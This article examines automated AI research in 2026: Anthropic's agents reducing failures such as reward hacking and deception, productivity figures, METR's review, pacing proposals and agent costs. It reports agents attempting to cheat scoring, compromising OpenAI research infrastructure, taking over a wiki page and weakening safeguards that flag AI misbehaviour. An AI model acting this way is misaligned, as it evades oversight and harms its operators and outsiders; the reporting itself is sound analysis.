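The next study was much more careful about the score. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, one at a time. Five agents shared each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. A separate copy of Claude then read the code and rejected methods that broke the rules, for example by copying the behaviour of a stronger model. If the method passed, the agent used it to train a small open model for about half an hour and received a score.

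The score is the share of the safety gap closed. If a model scores 0.4 on a benchmark where 1 is perfect, and training raises that to 0.7, the method has closed half of the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean. A method that closed 80, 80 and 10 percent of the gaps on three benchmarks would score 40 percent, compared with 57 under an ordinary average, so an agent could not get a high score by doing well on one benchmark and ignoring another. Methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions did not count.

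| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Pursues the measure of success and not what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Under pressure, states things it otherwise treats as false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with harmful requests in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
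| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

These methods transferred better than those in April. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times as large. The trained models behaved better in almost every test with Petri, an open-source tool in which an AI auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. The variety of benchmarks probably helped, because methods developed against a single benchmark did not generalise. Monitoring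 found cheating attempts in 2.4 percent of the transcripts, and the researchers excluded them.

The agents mostly refined known methods over many attempts, which is useful work that researchers rarely have time for. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods used one published technique, which trains a model on those of its own answers that did not give in to the user.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

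Chen's team also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each written about at least one of the failures. The participants had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then implemented and tested. On deception, Claude's best methods closed an average of 85 percent of the gap over several runs, while six human ideas closed an average of 20 percent.

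The two numbers measure different things. The 20 percent is an average across six people, who each made one attempt and could not revise it after seeing the result. The 85 percent comes from the best of roughly 150 attempts in each run, so luck also raises it. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, Claude's best method on deception did only 20 percent better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues do not treat the results as a direct comparison, and they suggest that people could refine the promising methods that agents find.

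The agents' cost advantage is smaller than the hourly rates suggest. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, while Anthropic pays its human researchers $150 an hour. But running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost $960, before the cost of the graphics chips that train the models, and eight hours of one researcher's time costs $1,200. For similar money, Anthropic gets either one untested idea from a human or about 150 tested ideas from the agents. Either could be the better purchase, depending on whether a reliable score exists.

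The researchers also compared 30 runs that started from the human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers on problems like these. However, every agent read the same human-written survey of earlier research, so even the agents that chose their own direction had access to many human ideas.

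### A weaker model trains a stronger one

In the last part of the August study, Anthropic tested a situation closer to the one it worries about. It had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of the company's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not new training methods. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65 percent of the safety gap across the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8.

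The winning solution used only about 2,400 training examples. Anthropic calls it roughly 15,000 times as efficient as its own alignment procedure, but that procedure has to deal with many problems beyond these ten. Unlike the agents working on small models, Sonnet 5 had the advantage of improving its solutions with Petri, which also supplied the final score, so this part of the study had no independent test. The researchers also did not check whether the better behaviour would survive the long training on other tasks that a commercial model goes through.

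Even so, this result matters more to AI companies than the other, because it involves a model close to the ones they sell and suggests that a slightly weaker model can do some of the work of aligning its successor. Nobody knows whether such a model can find failures that have no benchmark, which may be the most dangerous ones.

### Claude's share of Anthropic's work

The experiments had fixed problems and clear scores, which most work at an AI company lacks, so Anthropic's internal figures are a useful supplement. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, gives several measures and discusses their flaws fairly openly in its notes.

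By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its main software. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code, the share was a few percent. The company's leaders have given a figure of 90 percent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Both figures count only lines of code, so they leave out the work of deciding what a program should do. If an engineer spends a day on that work and Claude then writes the program in ten minutes, Claude is credited with every line, even though the engineer did most of the thinking.

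In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The article that reports this figure elsewhere compares it with the whole period from 2021 to 2025, which is a slightly different claim because output had already begun to rise in 2025. Anthropic says that eight times is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Software with twice as many lines is not twice as useful, and someone has to review the extra code. The company reports that human review has become a bottleneck, although Claude now checks every change too.

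The quality of the code is harder to establish. Many Anthropic employees think Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and is now about as good, though not all agree. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent. But another copy of Claude grades the results, and the mix of tasks changes from month to month.

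In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 members of its research teams how their output with Claude Mythos Preview, its best model at the time, compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was four times as much. People are poor judges of this because they have to imagine how long the work would have taken otherwise. Research by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, has found that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower, but it thinks many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster.

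Anthropic tests each new model by giving it a program that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the program run as fast as possible without changing what it does. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

The size of the speed-up depends on how slow the original program is. If the original takes 52 minutes and Claude cuts that to one, the speed-up is 52-fold. If an engineer had already cut it to four minutes, the same final program would be only four times as fast. Engineers have spent years speeding up the programs that train Anthropic's commercial models, so a 52-fold gain there is unlikely. The rise from 3-fold to 52-fold is more informative than the 52-fold figure alone, because every model started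 from the same code.

Unlike the earlier measures, which cover carrying out work, the last one covers judgment, which Anthropic considers people's main remaining advantage. Its researchers reviewed real sessions in which staff had used Claude to investigate a problem, such as a training run that kept crashing, and found 129 moments where the person took a wrong turn. They showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared each answer with what the person had done. It preferred the step suggested by Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, 51 percent of the time, and the one suggested by Mythos Preview 64 percent of the time.

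This comparison is easy to win, because the researchers chose moments when the person had made a poor decision. In a further 127 moments when the person's decision had been good, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. Nobody has measured how often each kind of moment comes up in ordinary research, so the two results cannot be combined into an overall rate. The judge is also a Claude model, which might favor the way other Claude models reason. As with the speed test, the improvement from one model to the next is more convincing than the scores themselves.

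Anthropic supplied all of these numbers, chose which to publish and sells the product they describe. Its co-founder Jack Clark told Axios that the company published them because it wanted to give people "a sense of what's coming" and to reach lawmakers early. Both the commercial motive and the one Clark gave are reasons to choose figures that make Claude look powerful. OpenAI's comparable figures have the same problem, so an outside check is valuable.

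### METR's review

METR has made one such check, though of an earlier model. In the section on automated research and development of a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field, because the model was not close to fully automating AI research, the field Anthropic knows best. Most of the company's tests of independent work were no longer informative because they had become too easy for its models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

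METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found serious problems with the survey. The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. Someone who thought the chance was 49 percent and someone who thought it was one in a thousand would have given the same answer, so the survey is not much use for showing that a risk is very low.

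Five of the 16 had at first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted only those five to ask what they had meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing reply as a no. METR expected the company to correct this. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-ups, but it had received only summaries of them. Anthropic also told participants that the survey was meant to help rule the danger in or out, and labelled the key question as being about abilities "we don't expect to see", which may have nudged people towards lower answers.

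METR also objected to Anthropic's underlying argument, which treated full automation as the point where the danger begins. METR argued that progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only set the direction. Anthropic's own June article makes much the same point and describes this scenario as the company's probable future.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Anthropic had not shown this, but METR relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, of it automating a dangerous field of research. The review does not cover Mythos Preview or later models, which did much better on Anthropic's tests.

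The review was also not completely independent. METR saw confidential material under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not. METR wants to limit such powers to removing sensitive details. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review for the next risk report, in August 2026, but had not done so.

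### A proposed wait between models

When AI speeds up the development of new models, people have less time to study each one before it helps build the next. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government for ways to slow development if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would include a speed limit on self-improvement. He rejects a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Under his proposal, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*). Anthropic has adopted its own wait of only 14 days, which could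 grow over time (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*).

David Sacks, a White House adviser, calls the plan regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, for instance by adding costs that smaller rivals cannot afford. According to Fortune (2026), he had argued earlier that an AI regulator would create long queues for approval and hold the United States back against China. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the leading company should set the pace for everyone. The charge of capture fits the plan's audits and risk assessments better than the wait, because a small company would find audits relatively expensive, while a wait mostly slows whoever has the strongest model. The wait may also achieve less than its length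 suggests, because a company could presumably keep using its previous model in the meantime.

### The five steps at Anthropic

In both experiments, people chose the question and built the scoring system. Claude formed the hypotheses and ran the tests, although people also suggested starting points in the April experiment. People and Claude both judged the results. Servers scored each method and Claude decided what to try next, but people designed the checks for cheating, tested whether methods transferred and decided what the findings meant. Anthropic and the human authors are responsible for the published claims.

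That is level 3 on King's scale, since the agents ran the whole loop within a fixed question. It is L2 on the AutoResearch scale, because a high score was not enough for anyone to accept a method. For example, the agents could not tell from their own scores that the method would fail in the test on Sonnet 4.

Claude's everyday work at Anthropic varies in level. An engineer who asks for a bug fix and reviews it is using Claude at level 1, while a researcher who spends a day directing it through an investigation is closer to level 2. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. An engineer supervised the work and estimated that it would have taken a person four years. A person had also chosen which errors were worth fixing, though by lines of code this may be the most impressive item in Anthropic's data.

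## OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI has set itself public deadlines for automating research. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first deadline, and it published measurements of how its researchers use AI agents. It published more measurements in November.

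### What the two goals require

OpenAI's September 2026 report *Research acceleration* defines a research intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Human direction makes this standard easier to meet, because people can turn a vague problem into a well-defined task first and correct the system as it works. The definition also sets no minimum success rate, so a system that completes some of the multi-day tasks could qualify even if it fails at most of them.

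Suppose a researcher notices that a chatbot loses track of the beginning of long documents, and suspects that the order of its training data is the cause. An automated research intern could train three small models on differently ordered data, test each on 500 long documents and plot the results. The researcher would still have to decide what to do if none of the orders helped. An automated researcher would start from a broader instruction, such as making the chatbot better with long documents, then find the problem, come up with a possible explanation and decide what to do if the experiment failed.

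OpenAI's description of the 2028 goal has changed. In *OpenAI Reveals Roadmap to 2028*, an account of the 2025 plan, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki presents "fully automated" researchers that can complete large projects independently. *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* (Bellan, 2025) also reported the goal as full automation. By September 2026, OpenAI was describing a system that would work "under human supervision" on deep learning and alignment. Business Report's *OpenAI's AI agents are now outworking humans* adds that the system would generate research questions and need less supervision than today's agents.

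The 2028 goal therefore adds larger projects and has the system choose at least some of the questions. Research by a system that met the newer description might still count as AI-assisted, because people could continue to decide which results to accept.

### How much the agents run

| Measure | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-workdays for each human workday | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| Median researcher's use per day, at list prices | More than $600 | $2,400 |
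| Use per day at the 90th percentile, at list prices | More than $7,000 | $23,000 |

The October figures come from OpenAI's second report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), as covered in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. The August figure of 3.1 is about 25 hours, roughly what one agent would log by running nonstop for a day. Four agents running for six hours each would log almost as much, whether they made a discovery or spent the time on a failed repair. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the number measures how much work OpenAI is handing to agents, not how many researchers they can replace. Until June, the agents' total running time was below the research staff's total working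 time.

The dollar amounts are what a customer would pay for the same use. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI does not disclose its own cost, which is probably lower. At list prices, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 over 250 working days, far more than most university groups could spend on one researcher.

The growth is still remarkable. According to the investor Tunguz, the median researcher used only $14 a day in late March. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* estimates the recent pace at list prices, and the median roughly quadrupled between mid-August and October. However, running time less than doubled over the same period. OpenAI says part of the rise in value may come from researchers switching to more expensive models, so the dollar figures probably exaggerate how much more work the agents did.

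OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and the people who maintain its computing systems.

Some of the less impressive numbers in the September report are better evidence that the agents are useful than the more impressive ones, though only for troubleshooting. Several teams held office hours to help colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also asked for technical help less often in one of the main internal channels, apparently without moving their questions to another channel. If the agents' answers had been bad, researchers would presumably have gone back to asking colleagues.

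The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August. OpenAI's computing power had grown considerably since 2025, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

### How often they succeed

For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours.

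The November report used an updated method and gave the share of tasks that agents finished with no human intervention.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The kind of task mattered at least as much as its length. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79 percent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, which runs finished models for users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the other 75 percent of these coding tasks as failures, but some may have succeeded after a person helped.

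OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rising success rates do not measure the models alone. Researchers who learn which tasks agents handle well will see more successes even if the agents stay the same. They may also trust agents with harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. The time estimates only partly correct for this, because two tasks that each take a person three hours can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent.

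### Can the intern do a task of a few days?

The longest tasks in these figures take eight hours, which is one working day. OpenAI's definition includes tasks of a few days.

In October, agents succeeded on 46 percent of the shorter tasks and 35 percent of those about twice as long, a drop of about a quarter. If every further doubling in length had the same proportional effect, they would finish roughly 27 percent of tasks of one to two days and 20 percent of tasks of two to four days. That would satisfy a definition with no minimum success rate, and human help would raise the numbers. But two data points are a weak basis for a trend, and longer projects can fail in new ways, for example if an early mistake spoils everything that follows.

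Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI chose the target, decided what would count as reaching it and did all the measuring. That doesn't make the announcement false. OpenAI stated the goal and the deadline almost a year in advance, calls its measurements preliminary and thinks the law should require AI companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. But it chose a loose definition, and its published success rates are weak evidence that it met the most demanding part.

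In July, Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. His opinion is informative because he works with both, but his employer sells GPT-5.6. A better test would be to give human interns and agents the same multi-day tasks and have judges evaluate the results without knowing which produced them.

In November, the research organisation Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none met the standard it expects of an employee, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which is newer than the models behind OpenAI's September announcement. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI research depends on are also getting harder to measure. These findings do not contradict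 OpenAI, because an employee is held to a higher standard than an intern, but they make it risky to assume that "research intern" means a junior colleague who can take on whatever work comes up.

### Six phases of AI research

Success rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. To see which tasks they keep for themselves, OpenAI used a list of more than 60 tasks, grouped into six phases, from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database that breaks down about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. Epoch AI made its own list because O\*NET describes computer research too broadly to track automation.

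| Phase | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, continue or stop | Giving a project half of next month's chips |
| Design | Research ideas and technical plans | Proposing a new way to order training data |
| Build | Code and data sets | Writing the program that reorders the data |
| Run | Training, tests, hardware and service to users | Restarting a training run that crashed overnight |
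| Analyse | Results of experiments, models and outside work | Working out why one version did better |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback and decisions | Explaining the result to the team that trains the next model |

OpenAI measured its agents' output in each of these phases by counting tokens. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, agents were producing more in every phase, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning, part of the Decide phase, was still a very small share of the output.

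Token counts understate planning, because a decision to cancel a project takes one sentence while the code for it may take thousands of lines. But other evidence also suggests that people still make most of the decisions. In interviews for the November report, OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They said the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra came from people.

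People may be losing their advantage in ideas. The same researchers said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for the first stage of training GPT-6.2 Astra, its successor. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep that advantage.

Proposing an idea is also easier to delegate to AI than choosing one. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked it what to investigate when they were exploring possible directions, but when they were developing a specific research question, they usually supplied the question or idea themselves and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it.

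Epoch AI also rates how far current AI automates each task, from 0 (not used) to 5 (autonomous), whereas King's scale rates whole systems. A rating of 4 from Epoch AI means that AI completes most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises. By a similar standard, Anthropic reports that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August. Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective. It also warns that future AI systems might do research in a way that does not resemble human work, in which case a list of human tasks would miss the most important changes.

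### Why faster agents do not speed up everything

Suppose a project takes 100 days. Writing code, running experiments and analysing results take 80 of them, and deciding what to do takes the other 20. If agents make the first part ten times faster, it takes 8 days. Deciding still takes 20, so the whole project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster.

To turn this into a formula, let *p* be the share of the original time that the agents speed up, and *s* how many times faster that part becomes. If the whole project used to take one unit of time, the unchanged part still takes 1 − *p*, and the faster part now takes *p*/*s*. The project as a whole is therefore faster by a factor of

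1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

With *p* = 0.8 and *s* = 10, the factor is 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. As the agents get faster, *p*/*s* shrinks towards zero, so the factor can never exceed 1/0.2, or 5. Computer engineers call the formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up.

| Share of the work that agents speed up | Twice as fast | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
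|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

If agents already do 80 percent of the work ten times faster, making them ten times faster again raises the overall speedup from 3.6 times to 4.8 times. Extending them to 95 percent of the work without making them any faster raises it to 6.9 times. This is why it matters that agents do little of the planning. In the 28-day project, the share of time spent deciding has grown from a fifth to more than two-thirds. OpenAI expects the same shift, with the tasks hardest to automate taking up more of its researchers' effort.

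The estimated productivity gains are much smaller than the agents' running time might suggest. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside assessment from earlier in 2026, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times. In OpenAI's November survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If a team's output is proportional to its size, this implies that the agents make each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive (1/0.6 ≈ 1.67). A team would get about the same gain if agents did 44 percent of its work ten times faster and the rest took as long as before.

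People's answers to a hypothetical question may be far off, and developers have overestimated AI's help before. METR used a different approach at Anthropic and found that scores on clearly defined tasks were rising 1.9 times as fast as in the past. It thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The Rundown AI cautions that this was not a controlled experiment and that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

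### What the formula leaves out

The formula's most obvious omission is computing power. Suppose that 30 of the 80 days in the example were spent waiting for training runs to finish. Faster agents would not shorten those runs, so only 50 days would speed up, and the overall gain would fall from 3.6 to 1.8. A smaller *p* would account for this, but the formula would still treat the waiting time as fixed, and the queue gets longer if every researcher's agents submit more experiments to the same chips. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink. In its survey, the median researcher would have given up 30 percent of the team's computing power to keep the agents, compared with 40 percent of its headcount.

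Agents also create new work, such as checking their results. If this takes people ten extra days, the 28-day project takes 38 days and is only 2.6 times faster. OpenAI faced extra work of this kind after it released a collection of mathematical results on 6 October. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, and it made further corrections later in the month.

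Other omissions make the formula too pessimistic. It treats the steps as sequential, but a researcher can plan the next project while agents work on the current one. It also treats the project as fixed, but when experiments take little work, a team can test 50 ideas instead of choosing five. This may lead to a better result and make choosing well less important, but only if there is enough computing power to test all 50.

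The formula also describes a single speed-up, but better agents might help build still better ones. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that if AI automates AI research, this feedback could outweigh diminishing returns, where each improvement is harder to find than the last. In the formula, both *p* and *s* would keep rising. Their argument is about what happens after automation, so this feedback would not remove the bottleneck while people still make the main decisions.

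### The training pause of summer 2026

Safety precautions can also slow research. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI links the pause to the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models. Some experiments continued, and most of those on its Astra models tested safety and security improvements.

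On 7 August, early signs that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities led to tighter rules for that model. Over the next week, the number of chips used for Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in the training work that OpenAI analysed. Researchers moved to other models, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. Restricting one model can therefore slow its development considerably while hardly reducing total training, so restricting only the most capable models may do little to slow AI development overall.

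OpenAI's account of its own safety is incomplete. Fortune (2026) reports that, shortly before the September announcement, evidence emerged that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed it. In October, OpenAI itself reported that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. An automated researcher would have far more opportunity to weaken such safeguards, since it would work on training and monitoring AI for long periods with less supervision.

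OpenAI argues that an automated researcher could also do safety research, and its staff put more effort into safety and alignment during 2026. The company admits it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

### When outsiders expect full automation

OpenAI's date of March 2028 is a goal. Outside forecasters disagree about how soon AI could take over AI research, partly because they define automation differently.

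*AI R&D Automation* gives a 60 percent chance of automated AI research and development by 2028. As evidence, it cites a test in which agents reproduce the results of published papers. The best score rose from 21.5 percent in September 2024 to 95.5 percent in December 2025. But reproducing a paper is mostly building, running and analysing, because the original researchers have already decided what was worth studying.

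*ESNI Tasks Unlock AI's Iterative Superpowers* estimates about a 30 percent chance that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028, up from an earlier 15 percent, and gives a median date of early 2031. (ESNI tasks are software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas.) It counts AI research as automated once an AI company would lose less by dismissing all its human researchers than by going back to the AI of 2020. It also estimates that agents' judgment improves two to three times more slowly than their ability to carry out tasks. If that is right, success rates on delegated tasks are a poor guide to when AI will take over the last decisions humans make.

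Neither forecast is directly comparable with OpenAI's goal. A supervised system that completes large projects could meet the goal in 2028 even if people still set its direction and full automation takes until 2031 or later. OpenAI will probably also judge for itself whether it has met the goal, as it did with the intern.

According to Epoch AI, many forecasts of this kind extend trends that are easy to measure, such as computing power or the length of the tasks that AI can finish. But those tasks leave out much of what researchers do, including running several projects at once with no clear test of success. Epoch AI hopes that tracking automation task by task will give forecasters a better trend to extend.

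### The five steps at OpenAI

People still set OpenAI's research priorities and choose most of the questions. They also form many of the hypotheses, though agents contribute to some, as Codex did for GPT-6.2 Astra. Agents write much of the code and run and monitor many of the experiments, often with human help on longer tasks. They also analyse results, but people decide which ones to pursue and whether to scale up, pause or release a model. The company is responsible for what it builds and for what its agents do.

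The research intern fits level 2 on King's scale because it links several tasks while people control the work and step in repeatedly. It is also at L2 on the AutoResearch scale, because people still decide which results to trust. The researcher that OpenAI wants by March 2028 would reach King's level 4 if it framed its own smaller questions and carried out large projects between human reviews. OpenAI's current description of the goal falls short of level 5 because people would still supervise the work.

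## Who gets the models, the computing power and the laboratories

A researcher at OpenAI can run several AI agents all day without applying for a grant. Scientists elsewhere have to find the money to do so, and some also need a robotic laboratory or a model that is not for sale.

| Kind of research | What a scientist needs | How someone outside the companies can get it |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted tasks, such as searching papers or checking code | A subscription | Buy one, or use a free account or an open model |
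| Long projects run by agents | A large inference budget | Pay for the use, or win credits from a company or a government |
| Closed loops with physical experiments | A robotic laboratory | Rent time in one, or join an institution that has one |
| Discoveries at the limit of what AI can do | A model that its developer has not released | Work for the company, or wait for an invitation |

Subscriptions are the smallest obstacle. OpenAI offers free accounts to academics, Google is gradually opening its Gemini for Science prototypes, and anyone with suitable computers can run Intern-S1. Overcoming the other three obstacles costs much more or requires someone's permission.

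### What a year of agents costs

OpenAI's measurements of its own staff's use are the best public guide to the cost of heavy use. The table converts OpenAI's daily figures, at list prices, to yearly costs, assuming 230 working days.

Grants and salaries vary widely, so the comparison uses round figures of $250,000 a year for a grant and $60,000 a year for a doctoral student's pay and fees.

| OpenAI researcher | Use per day | Use per year | Number of grants | Number of doctoral students |
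|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, August | $600 | $138,000 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| Median, October | $2,400 | $552,000 | 2.2 | 9.2 |
| 90th percentile, August | $7,000 | $1,610,000 | 6.4 | 27 |
| 90th percentile, October | $23,000 | $5,290,000 | 21 | 88 |

One person working like the median OpenAI researcher in August would use more than half the grant. At the October level, one person would need more than two grants, before paying for salaries, chemicals or equipment.

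Most university scientists would need less than this. OpenAI's staff work almost entirely on computers, while a biologist who has to wait a week for cells to grow has less work to give to agents. Scientists who pay from their own grants also choose more carefully what to delegate. But a computer scientist who wanted to compete with OpenAI in AI research would need a budget of this size, and probably extra computing power to run experiments.

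### Why spending can rise while prices fall

These prices will fall. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell by a factor of about 13 each year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a set of doctoral-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

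If costs fall 13-fold a year, a scientist who is content with today's capability would only have to wait for it to become affordable. Work that costs $138,000 today would cost about $10,600 in a year and $820 in two. Even the $1.6 million user's work would cost less than $10,000 after two years.

The 13-fold figure is an average. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of achieving a newly reached score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, possibly because companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that vary even more, from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

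Benchmark questions are also much tidier than research problems. The cost of a correct answer leaves out the failed attempts on a longer task, the software around the model and the person who checks the result. In a comment on the article, Nils Lehr adds that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so part of the fall in price may come from a subsidy that could end.

Spending can rise even as prices fall, because laboratories may give agents more work. If work that costs a laboratory $138,000 becomes 13 times cheaper but the laboratory delegates 20 times as much, its bill rises to about $212,000. Scientists also tend to switch to the newest models, which cost more to run. *The Price of Progress* found that running the best available models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the models were bigger and reasoned for longer.

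OpenAI's staff have followed this pattern. The programmer Simon Willison reproduces a chart in which the median researcher's daily use rises from about $150 in June 2026 to about $600 in late August. Google DeepMind expects laboratories' total spending on agents to rise too, as agents take on longer and more complex tasks. It wants governments to decide quickly whether scientists need bigger grants or a separate fund for agents.

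The supply of computing power is growing much more slowly than its use by OpenAI's scientists. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If scientists everywhere tried to increase their use as quickly as OpenAI's did, there would not be enough computing power for all of them, and those with the most money would get most of it.

Falling prices help least when being first matters. OpenAI spent several million dollars on computing for its Navier–Stokes proof. If the bill was $5 million, the same effort might cost about $30,000 two years later. Many mathematics departments could afford that, but OpenAI has already solved the problem.

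### Evidence that access is widening

Scientists can avoid paying for each use by running an open model on their own machines. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trailed the best models of any kind by a year or less. A laboratory that runs its own model can also keep its unpublished ideas from AI companies, and no supplier can withdraw the model.

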